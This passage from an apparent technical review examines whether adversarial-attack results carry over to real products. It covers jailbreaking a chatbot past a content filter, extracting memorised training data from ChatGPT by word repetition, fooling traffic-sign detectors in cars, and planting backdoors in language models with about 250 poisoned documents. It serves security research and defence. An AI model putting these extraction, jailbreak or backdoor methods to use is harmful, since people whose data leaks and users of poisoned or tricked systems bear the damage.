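When Howe and colleagues tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful questions, larger models were consistently harder to attack. They attribute this to the models' safety training, but the task had also changed from classifying texts to answering questions. They also trained their own classifiers on attacked texts with the correct labels (adversarial training). On several tasks, five rounds of this lowered GCG's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness.

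On the spam task, the larger models kept most of this protection when the attacker inserted the extra word pieces slightly before the end of the text, but no model reliably kept it when the pieces came at the beginning. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied encoders that match questions to documents, and also found that robustness followed a smooth curve only after adversarial training. Extrapolating from small models to a large one therefore requires knowing how developers trained the large one.

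The effect of size also depends on how the input changes. *FLUKE* (2025) altered mathematics problems and measured how much this disrupted the answers of three Llama 3.1 models (lower scores are better):

| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |

Results from the smallest model would have predicted the effect of negation on the larger models fairly well, but the effect of misspellings poorly. Nearly all the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

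Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models are generally more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that robustness rises with a model's capacity. In its tests of Qwen2.5, robustness rose up to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion one (0.57 compared with 0.60). The 3-billion model has more layers (36 compared with 28), so parameter count may be a poor measure of capacity. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score possible answers during chatbot training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

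Larger models appear more secure partly because they take more computation to run, so an attack on them can require more computation even if it succeeds just as often. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much attackers achieve per unit of computation. From the smallest to the largest model tested, this fell by a factor of 19.7 for the GCG attack but only 2.6 for another attack, JailBroken.

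Very small models can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested how models perform when software splits words into unusual pieces. A model with 4 billion parameters often failed to follow the instructions for multiple-choice questions, which made its robustness scores almost arbitrary. Researchers who used it as a stand-in for larger models might mistake these failures for a weakness that attackers could exploit in those models.

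Adjusting the BERT success rate for model size alone isn't enough to estimate a product's rate, because whether the rate should go up or down depends on the task, the attack and the training.

### BERT-type classifiers inside products

The BERT evidence applies more directly to products that contain a similar classifier. *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines* (2024) calls classifiers built on transformers, the type of network behind BERT, integral to applications in healthcare and cybersecurity. Howe and colleagues point out that moderation and content filters are often classifiers. A fine-tuned encoder that filters spam produces the same kind of output as the BERT model Jin and colleagues studied, and may be about the same size.

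TextFooler needs confidence scores to find the most influential words, but an attacker facing a deployed filter may see only whether a message was blocked or allowed. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3 per cent after the attack, compared with 11.5 per cent for the full method. Hiding the scores could therefore weaken TextFooler considerably, although an attacker could estimate them with a surrogate model.

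If the filter protects a chatbot, the altered request has to pass the filter and still get a harmful answer. The overall success rate is:

P(harmful answer) = P(request passes) × P(harmful answer, given that it passes)

If 80 per cent of altered requests get past the filter and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 10 per cent of those, the attack succeeds 8 per cent of the time. The altered request only has to keep enough of its meaning for the chatbot to act on it. Morris and colleagues' limits may therefore be too strict for this case, since a clumsy sentence that a human reader would reject could still work. But if a word swap changes how the chatbot interprets the request, the attack fails even if the request gets past the filter.

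### Memorised text behind a chatbot

A product can also look safer than the model it is built on. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to make models reproduce memorised training text. They prompted each model with short random strings and searched nine terabytes of web text for its output, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

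Only 0.02 per cent of the output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, belonged to such a match, compared with 0.85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related model without the chat format. A user can't easily make a chatbot continue an arbitrary text, because it replies to the text instead, and its training may also lead it to decline.

Nasr and colleagues then found that asking the chatbot to repeat one word forever could make it stop repeating and produce memorised text, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200. They gave both models the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages and checked whether the models could produce the next 50 word pieces. The chatbot did so for 3.5 per cent of the passages and the related model for 75 per cent, although every passage had come from the chatbot.

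The researchers selected passages that they had already extracted, so these percentages do not measure how much of all the training data the models had memorised. The related model had also received some further training after its initial training on web text, so it was not exactly the model beneath the chatbot. But the comparison shows that safety and chat training can hide a weakness from ordinary tests without removing it. The earlier attack on open models barely worked on ChatGPT, but the finding that attackers can extract training data still applied.

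Testing a small model in place of a larger one can also make the larger one look safer than it is. Memorised text made up 0.29 per cent of the output of LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 0.79 per cent of the output of LLaMA 65B. Models of the same size can differ too. Mistral 7B produced about 13 times as many different memorised passages as Falcon 7B, though this may be partly because the web collection was closer to Mistral's training data.

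Nasr and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in August 2023, worked with the company to reduce it, and waited 90 days before publishing. The word-repetition attack did not work on any other production model they tested, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models. The attack and its success rate are therefore historical. However, blocking one prompt does not delete memorised text from a model's parameters, so if this attack failed on a current chatbot, that would be weak evidence that no other attack could extract it.

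### Conclusions from four proof-of-concept attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Natural Language Processing (NLP) Systems*, Aljuaid and Liu (2025) generalize from four published proofs of concept. One attack alters characters, one alters words, one alters whole sentences, and the fourth combines changes at several levels. All four attacks succeeded. They conclude that the cases exposed the vulnerability of language-processing systems and that retraining the models on adversarial examples successfully addressed the problem.

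Four cases can show that attacks at each of these levels are possible against the models tested. Comparing them can also suggest common causes, which researchers could look for elsewhere. But the cases cannot show how many deployed systems are vulnerable or how often attacks on them succeed. Researchers usually publish a proof of concept because the attack worked, so four successes out of four are unsurprising. Even a random sample of four would be too small, because if 47 per cent of systems were vulnerable, all four would be vulnerable about one time in twenty.

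The conclusion about retraining needs more support, because other experiments gave mixed results. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on adversarial examples, its accuracy under attack on MR rose only from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement on the same dataset. Howe and colleagues retrained repeatedly, which worked much better except when the attacker moved the added text to the beginning. A successful defence in four cases may therefore depend on the particular attack and retraining method.

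Aljuaid and Liu also recommend closer collaboration, supportive regulation, awareness campaigns and continuous monitoring. These measures may be worthwhile, but attacks on four models cannot show whether they would reduce the number of successful attacks on companies.

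## From YOLO detectors to commercial vehicles

Fooling a car's detector is only part of a successful attack on the car. A patch on a stop sign reaches the detector through a moving camera, whereas an altered review reaches a text classifier exactly as the attacker wrote it. Other software then processes the detector's output before the car brakes or drives on. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) call an attack model-level if it makes a model fail in isolation, and system-level if it alters the car's surroundings so that the whole vehicle violates a functional or safety requirement, for example by driving past a stop line. They selected only 21 papers on system-level attacks from 9,748 search results, though they filtered by publication venue as well as by subject.

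### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose someone sticks a patch on a stop sign to fool the detector in an approaching car. The sign's width in the camera image is s = Lf/D, where L is the sign's real width, f is the camera's focal length and D is the distance from the camera to the sign. At 40 metres the sign looks half as wide as at 20, so the patch may shrink to a few pixels and lose the details that would have fooled the detector. Distance can also help the attacker, because detectors have more trouble with small signs even without a patch.

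The detector examines each frame separately, so an attack succeeds at the model level in any frame where the detector misses the sign. A tracker then links detections across frames. It typically starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With these values, hiding a sign for five frames changes nothing if the tracker is already following it. The tracker also ignores a false sign that appears in only three frames, but one that appears in four in a row can remain tracked through the next five misses.

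The planner decides how to respond to the signs the car is tracking. A planner that also used map data might ignore a stop sign detected on a motorway. Without such a check, a small recognition error can cause a dangerous manoeuvre, such as braking hard on a fast road because of a false 5 km/h speed limit.

The detector must find the sign while the controller still has room to stop the car. A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is about 20 metres at 35 miles an hour with a = 6. If an attack hides the sign until the car is closer than this, the car will pass the stop line even if the detector then finds the sign in every frame. An attack that works at 40 metres but fails at 25 leaves the car enough room to stop.

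Some driving systems use a single model to turn camera frames directly into driving commands. They have no separate tracker that could cancel a detector's error.

### Three published attacks on four commercial vehicles

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of academic attacks on commercial vehicles. The researchers reproduced three published attacks, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They did not use YOLOv7, so their results are not a direct test of the patches in the opening example. As in the tests of commercial image services, the attacks had to transfer to whatever detectors the cars contained.

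The researchers tested 30 combinations of vehicle, attack and sign, covering four vehicles and two types of sign, and ran each combination three times. Two succeeded on every run and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported on academic models.

Neither average describes an individual car well. If every run had independently had a 6.67 per cent chance of success, five or six combinations would probably have succeeded at least once, nearly all of them on just one run of the three. Instead, each combination either always worked or never did. Success therefore seems to have depended on whether the attack suited the particular car and sign, and very little on chance from run to run. One vehicle was more vulnerable than the results in the original papers suggested, because an attack with a moderate success rate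 on academic models fooled it every time. Three runs are too few to show that the attack would always work on that car, but they do show that a car can be vulnerable even when the average success rate is low.

The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour. At that speed, a camera recording 20 frames a second would take about 268 frames over the last 30 metres, compared with about 38 at 35 miles an hour. The slow test gave the car many more chances to detect a hidden sign or report a false one. Even a very late detection would also leave enough time to stop, because a car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 5 miles an hour stops in less than half a metre.

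The paper does not name the cars. This makes the results harder to misuse, but owners cannot tell whether their car is affected, and other researchers cannot check whether a software update has changed the result.

### Why sign memory favours false signs

In three of the four vehicles, the researchers found what they call spatial memorization, meaning that the car remembers a sign it has detected even if the detector misses it in later frames. Testers have to allow for this, because a sign remembered from one run might count as a success in the next. Before each new run, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, moved the car away from the test site and made sure that its memory had cleared.

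Suppose a car has n moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack fools the detector at each moment with probability p. If one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed at every moment. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are:

P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

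P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second formula subtracts the probability that the attack fails at all n moments. With n = 10:

| Success at each moment (p) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.516 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 99.9% |

Over ten moments, a hiding attack needs a success rate of about 93 per cent at each moment to have an even chance of working every time, while a false sign needs only about 7 per cent to have an even chance of working at least once.

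The middle row uses the 51.6 per cent average from academic models. Papers on these attacks usually report the share of frames in which the detector fails. If the average measures this, a hiding attack with that rate would almost always fail on a car with a memory, even if the car used the same detector as the attacker's surrogate. The surrounding system and the definition of success changed along with the model, so the fall from 51.6 to 6.67 per cent does not show that commercial detectors are eight times harder to fool.

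If a false-sign attack fails, poor transfer between models is a more likely reason than memory, which makes such attacks easier. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, an older false-sign attack called SIB fooled its surrogate, YOLOv3, in 98.6 per cent of cases but YOLOv5 in only 0.5 per cent.

The NDSS researchers defined two measures of success, SysHA for attacks that hide a real sign and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear. Like the two formulas, these measures account for the car's memory, so two attacks that fool the same share of frames can score very differently. When the researchers rescored existing attacks with these measures, some results contradicted conclusions in earlier papers.

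The assumption of independence is doubtful because successive frames look almost the same. If a patch fails in one frame at 12 metres, it will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case where every moment has the same outcome, both probabilities equal p, so a hiding attack with p = 0.9 would succeed 90 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent. The success rate also changes as the car gets closer, so no single p describes the whole approach.

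The chance of hiding a sign throughout cannot be higher than the attack's lowest success rate at any moment. A hiding attack that works perfectly at nine distances and never at the tenth will therefore always fail against a car that remembers a single detection. For an attack that creates a false sign, the chance that the sign appears at least once cannot be lower than the attack's highest success rate at any moment. Both limits hold whether or not the results at different moments are independent.

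Both formulas also change if the car needs several detections in a row before it stores a sign in memory. With p = 0.5, ten independent moments and a requirement of four consecutive detections, a false sign would register only 24.5 per cent of the time, while a real one would stay hidden 75.5 per cent of the time, so the hiding attack would succeed more often. The formulas show how memory could cause the pattern, but we can't use them to predict the rate for a given car because someone who sees only the dashboard can't easily tell how many detections it requires.

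### Stop signs in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues combined real video with simulated driving to test whether hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them at the roadside along the direction of driving, from 45 metres away down to 4. They ran four detectors on the video and measured how often each one missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections of the sign at the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers for braking and steering.

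The tests covered five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with ten runs per pair at each speed. On average, the attacks fooled the detectors in about 45 per cent of frames, but the car stopped correctly in all 150 runs. It always began tracking the stop sign before it reached its minimum braking distance.

The results for FTE on YOLOv5 show why. Wang and colleagues later designed an improved version of the attack, and its results are in the last column.

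| Distance | Misses, ordinary sign | Misses, original attack | Misses, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

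The original attack worked best at distances where the detector often missed ordinary signs too. Between 20 and 25 metres, just before a car travelling at 35 miles an hour has to brake, the detector still found the attacked sign in 88.2 per cent of frames.

As with the commercial image services, ordinary errors account for some of the measured success. RP2 had the highest success rate in the study, and YOLOv2 missed the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames. But YOLOv2 never detected even an unpatched sign beyond 20 metres, and frames at those distances account for 55.5 of the 71.2 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the sign slightly more often with the patch than without it.

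Wang and colleagues found two faults in how the attacks' designers had accounted for distance. First, the designers had optimised each patch over a range of sign sizes, treating every size as equally likely. For a car approaching at constant speed, however, the number of frames in which the sign has width s is proportional to 1/s², because the sign grows slowly when far away and quickly when near. A width of 50 pixels therefore occurs about four times as often as a width of 100. Second, the designers had chosen the range of sizes without considering where the car has to brake.

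The redesigned attacks used the 1/s² distribution and concentrated on the distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the minimum braking distance. The table shows how often the simulated car then drove past the stop line, in ten runs at each speed:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
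| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10 per cent figure required a further change to the patch. Each correction alone raised the violation rate by only 20 to 28 percentage points on average, while the two together raised it by about 70. Wang and colleagues left out other speeds because they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. However, their first set of results shows no failures with ordinary signs at any speed.

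Redesigning FTE for YOLOv5 raised the share of frames it fooled from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, still below the original RP2's 71.2 per cent on YOLOv2. But the redesigned FTE made the car run the stop sign every time at 35 miles an hour, while the original RP2 never did at any speed. Ranking attacks by the share of frames they fool can therefore be a poor way to tell which ones endanger a car.

The original attacks' failure also depended partly on the simulated car. Wang and colleagues retested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 miles an hour with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. With the stronger braking, the original attack never caused a violation. With the gentler braking, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. Across all six combinations, the original attack's violation rate averaged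 18 per cent and the redesigned attack's about 98 per cent. The claim that earlier attacks have no system-level effect is therefore too strong, even for this simulator.

The simulation also deleted detections at random, which made misses independent within each distance range. With one setting, the tracker dropped a sign only after 40 misses in a row. A detector that misses 90 per cent of frames at random has a 1.5 per cent chance of missing every frame in a given run of 40. Real misses tend to come in streaks, which would make long runs more likely, so the simulation may have understated how often hiding attacks succeed.

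Attacks on pedestrian detection affected the simulated car more, even before they were redesigned. When Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian in a T-shirt with a published adversarial pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs, and in 82 per cent after they redesigned the pattern. With the original pattern, a car using YOLOv2 hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 miles an hour or more, while one using YOLOv5 hit the pedestrian in no runs at 25 miles an hour and in 60 per cent at 35. Wang and colleagues do not give collision rates for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions may be due to poor detection rather than the attack.

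### A speed-sign attack on a real car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe what they believe was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial recognition system in real driving. They altered speed-limit signs so a car would read a different limit. They trained surrogate classifiers on a public collection of German traffic signs and restricted the changes to shades of grey, which can look like wear or sun damage.

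The researchers expected fewer than 5 per cent of the attacks to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 metres and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They scored each candidate by how often it fooled this classifier, counting only the angles at which the classifier identified the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the researchers chose from these by hand.

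They placed the printed signs and unaltered ones around a test track in Israel and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The NDSS study found the same all-or-nothing pattern.

The 40 per cent success rate applies only to signs that had passed the selection. A candidate picked at random from the original 1,500 would probably have a much lower chance of success. However, a real attacker could use the same selection process, which needs a screen, a camera and a second classifier but no access to the car's software. The rate after selection is more relevant to such an attacker.

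Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed limit the attacker had chosen or if the recognition system froze. Some signs unexpectedly froze it for about a minute, an effect that testing the classifier alone could not have revealed. If the car did not react to a sign, they counted the attack as a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence, although the same outcome would be a success in a study of hiding attacks.

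### False signs on two commercial cars in 2025

A newer attack achieved a much higher success rate on commercial cars. DiffSign, a method by Ma and colleagues, uses an image generator to produce pictures that a detector recognises as a traffic sign but most people do not. It adjusts the picture until YOLOv5 detects the chosen sign, while also removing obvious clues such as the word "STOP". An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

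Researchers tested 60-centimetre posters on the recognition systems of two cars from unnamed leading brands. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either ahead of the car or at the side. They counted an attack as successful if the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display, which happened in 97 per cent of passes.

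This result is compatible with the 6.67 per cent in the earlier vehicle test, because Ma and colleagues used a different attack with a single goal, which a car's memory makes easier to achieve. They also chose their surrogate partly because attacks built on YOLOv5 had already transferred to commercial vehicles. However, their result undermines the use of the earlier test as evidence that commercial cars generally resist attacks built on academic detectors. Both teams used YOLOv5, but the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly every pass with a different attack and goal.

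Their measurements on open detectors also illustrate the effect of memory. At night, the false stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 47.8 per cent of frames. If a car had ten independent chances to detect the sign and remembered it after one detection, it would register the sign 99.8 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues likewise argue that such an attack could reach 100 per cent success against the recognition system as a whole, but they tested the commercial cars only by day and with the other two signs.

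A false sign on the dashboard display does not prove that the car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, with ten runs for each attack. DiffSign made the simulated car stop every time, while three older attacks never did, although one of them had fooled the detectors in 45.8 per cent of cases on average in an earlier test. Ma and colleagues attribute the three failures mainly to range. The SIB attack worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from as far away as 30. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the display, but to stop the car, it must also come early enough for the planner to act.

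Of 121 participants, 21 per cent thought DiffSign's pictures contained something that looked like a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for pictures of actual signs. But only 41 per cent thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so a poster of one might still attract attention from people who don't see a sign in it.

### Physical tests without the car's own software

When a study's title or summary calls an attack "physical" or "real-world", it often means only that the researchers printed the attack and photographed it. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the researchers drove a Tesla Model Y past a sign marked with fluorescent ink that glows under an ultraviolet lamp. But the Tesla only carried a dashboard camera, and a separate computer ran open models on the video. The study's success rates therefore describe YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and four classifiers, not Tesla's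 software. The rates also depended strongly on the light. The attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 91.6 per cent of frames at 200 lux, a measure of brightness, but in only 31.5 per cent at 3,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, so the hiding attack might do even worse in ordinary daylight.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested open classifiers on photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper. For a given camera, a sign's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance, so a sign printed at a third of its real width looks as large at 5 metres as a full-size sign does at 15. The distances in such a test therefore differ from those at which the attack would work on a road.

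Distance also limits a test of a defence in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The researchers photographed a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars across it at four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four designs with the defence did so in 12. A car at 35 miles an hour covers the longest of these distances in 0.3 seconds, so the photographs show the sign only at the end of an approach. The researchers had also built the attack for fixed models, not for the defended ones, and left attacks designed with access to the defended network to future work.

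Other recent studies do measure driving but use open software. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four models that plan a car's path directly from its sensors. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100 per cent success rate against all four. A patch of random texture also scored 100 per cent against one of them, but *Off the Rails* calls that score spurious because the patch did not change any model's collision rate. The main success rate can therefore count changes that do not make a collision more likely, even in a test of planning. Results from one drive can also mislead, since patches produced a collision rate of no more than 3.7 per cent on one of the models over all the recorded drives.

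*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports an attack meant to take a car to the wrong place. The attacker drives in front of the victim and shows it a series of patches on a display, choosing each one to steer the victim along the attacker's route. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes (87 per cent). It also worked on a DonkeyCar, a model car. The tests measured whether the attack caused the intended harm, which most tests on real cars have not done, but the victims were a simulated car and a model one. To work on a commercial vehicle, the patches would have to fool its detectors and get past any memory, tracker or other check between its camera and its steering.

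## Attackers assumed in papers and attackers met in practice

A study's result may not apply to a product with the same model, data and surrounding software if the product faces a different attacker. In the invented figures for the film website, replacing a white-box expert with an ordinary account holder lowered the attack success rate more than any other change. Worst-case tests assume a more powerful attacker than most products face, but researchers can also assume one who is too weak, for instance by testing a defence only against attacks that weren't designed to get around it.

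### A survey of 271 practitioners

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the attackers assumed in published research with the access that companies give to outsiders. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data, about half of whom had models in production. The survey excluded people who only used services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about products built on another company's chatbot.

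The survey covered six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference, which uses a model's parameters to work out general properties of its training data. All six were possible against some participants' systems, but the access they need was often rare. Only 4.1 per cent of participants let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6 per cent. (These percentages are shares of all 271 participants, including those who skipped a question.)

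Outsiders could access the training data directly in 6.6 per cent of cases. If a company collects data from the web, they might also alter it at its source. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Most participants took either very little or a large part of their data from public sources, and the range that researchers usually study was the least common. If a company takes 20 per cent of its data from the web, an attacker would have to alter half of that web data to reach the 10 per cent that most of these papers treat as the minimum.

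Query budgets showed a similar mismatch:

| Queries an outsider can make | Participants | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the query limits that companies set least often. This matters less than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where 100,000 are allowed. Adding up the table's rows shows that an attack needing 100 queries fits the limits of about 29 per cent of participants' systems, and one needing 1,000 fits about 24 per cent. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 therefore raises the share of systems it fits by only five percentage points,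 while cutting it to a handful could add another 15.

The data differed too. More than half of the participants used between 10 and 1,000 features per input, where a feature is a single number such as a customer's age or account balance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Many image attacks work by adding up the effects of tiny changes to thousands of numbers, so they may do worse when an input has only 50 numbers and the attacker can't change some of them. Grosse and colleagues found little research on such data.

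The participants reported only the access they knew about, and an intruder in the company's network would have more. The survey also measured only the opportunity to attack, so it cannot show how many people would try.

### Poisoning through compromised phones

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without uploading their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. Google uses this method to train the model that predicts the next word in its Gboard keyboard. Someone who controls enough phones could send back harmful updates and make the shared model less accurate for everyone.

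Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the threat of poisoning attacks on federated learning. Those studies typically simulated 50 to 100 devices and let the attacker control 20 to 50 per cent of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent. At the researchers' estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion.

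They consider 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum if the attacker only changes the data on a phone, and 0.01 per cent if the attacker breaks into the phone and rewrites its update. For Gboard, that would be a million phones or 100,000. They simulated both attacks with thousands of devices and a server that simply averaged the updates:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of devices |
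|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper's results section instead gives losses of about 5 points for altered data and 2 points for rewritten updates. When the server limited the size of each update, a defence that takes little computation, no attack at these realistic levels caused a loss of more than about one point on any dataset.

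Shejwalkar and colleagues call even simple averaging highly robust, which seems too strong. Two of the losses in the table are about 10 points, and they themselves warn that a company may never notice a loss of a few points because it does not know what accuracy it could have reached. The result also depends on how many devices the server selects. If a share M of all devices is compromised and the server picks n at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised device is:

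1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

If 0.01 per cent of devices are compromised and the server selects 50, the largest selection in most of the paper's tests, the chance of selecting at least one compromised device is 0.5 per cent. The paper reports that production servers may select up to 5,000 devices, which raises the chance to 39 per cent. A single update rewritten by an attacker can ruin an unprotected average, so the evidence supports using the update limit much more strongly than it supports going without it.

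Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which had a stake in the result. The team based its realistic limits partly on discussions among experts, and it studied only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, not backdoors.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker poisoning a language model controls a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This assumption made poisoning look harder than it was, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would therefore need more documents for each new generation of models.

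Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To plant a backdoor, they added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text. The model was meant to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

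The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length, so assuming that an attacker must control that percentage overstated the number of documents needed by a factor of roughly 600.

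Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and for Llama it hardly changed when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments do not show that someone with 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would have to get through the company's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training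 on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current production model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are compatible with these because the attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to make a model less accurate in general needs poisoned updates that outweigh honest ones about the same inputs. Honest documents almost never contain a backdoor's secret trigger phrase, so training on them does little to undo the model's learned response to it. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text.

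Both studies show that stating an attacker's budget as a percentage can mislead. A quarter of 100 simulated devices is only 25, but compromising a quarter of Gboard's users would cost far more. Even 0.1 per cent of a training set can be a large number of documents. The survey's figures can mislead in the same way. A company that takes 2 per cent of its data from the web is far below the shares in most poisoning papers, but 2 per cent of a large collection can contain far more than 250 documents. Nearly half of the participants also fine-tuned models from other organisations, and could inherit a backdoor even if nobody tampered with their own data.

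### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of published attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence before attacking it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model.

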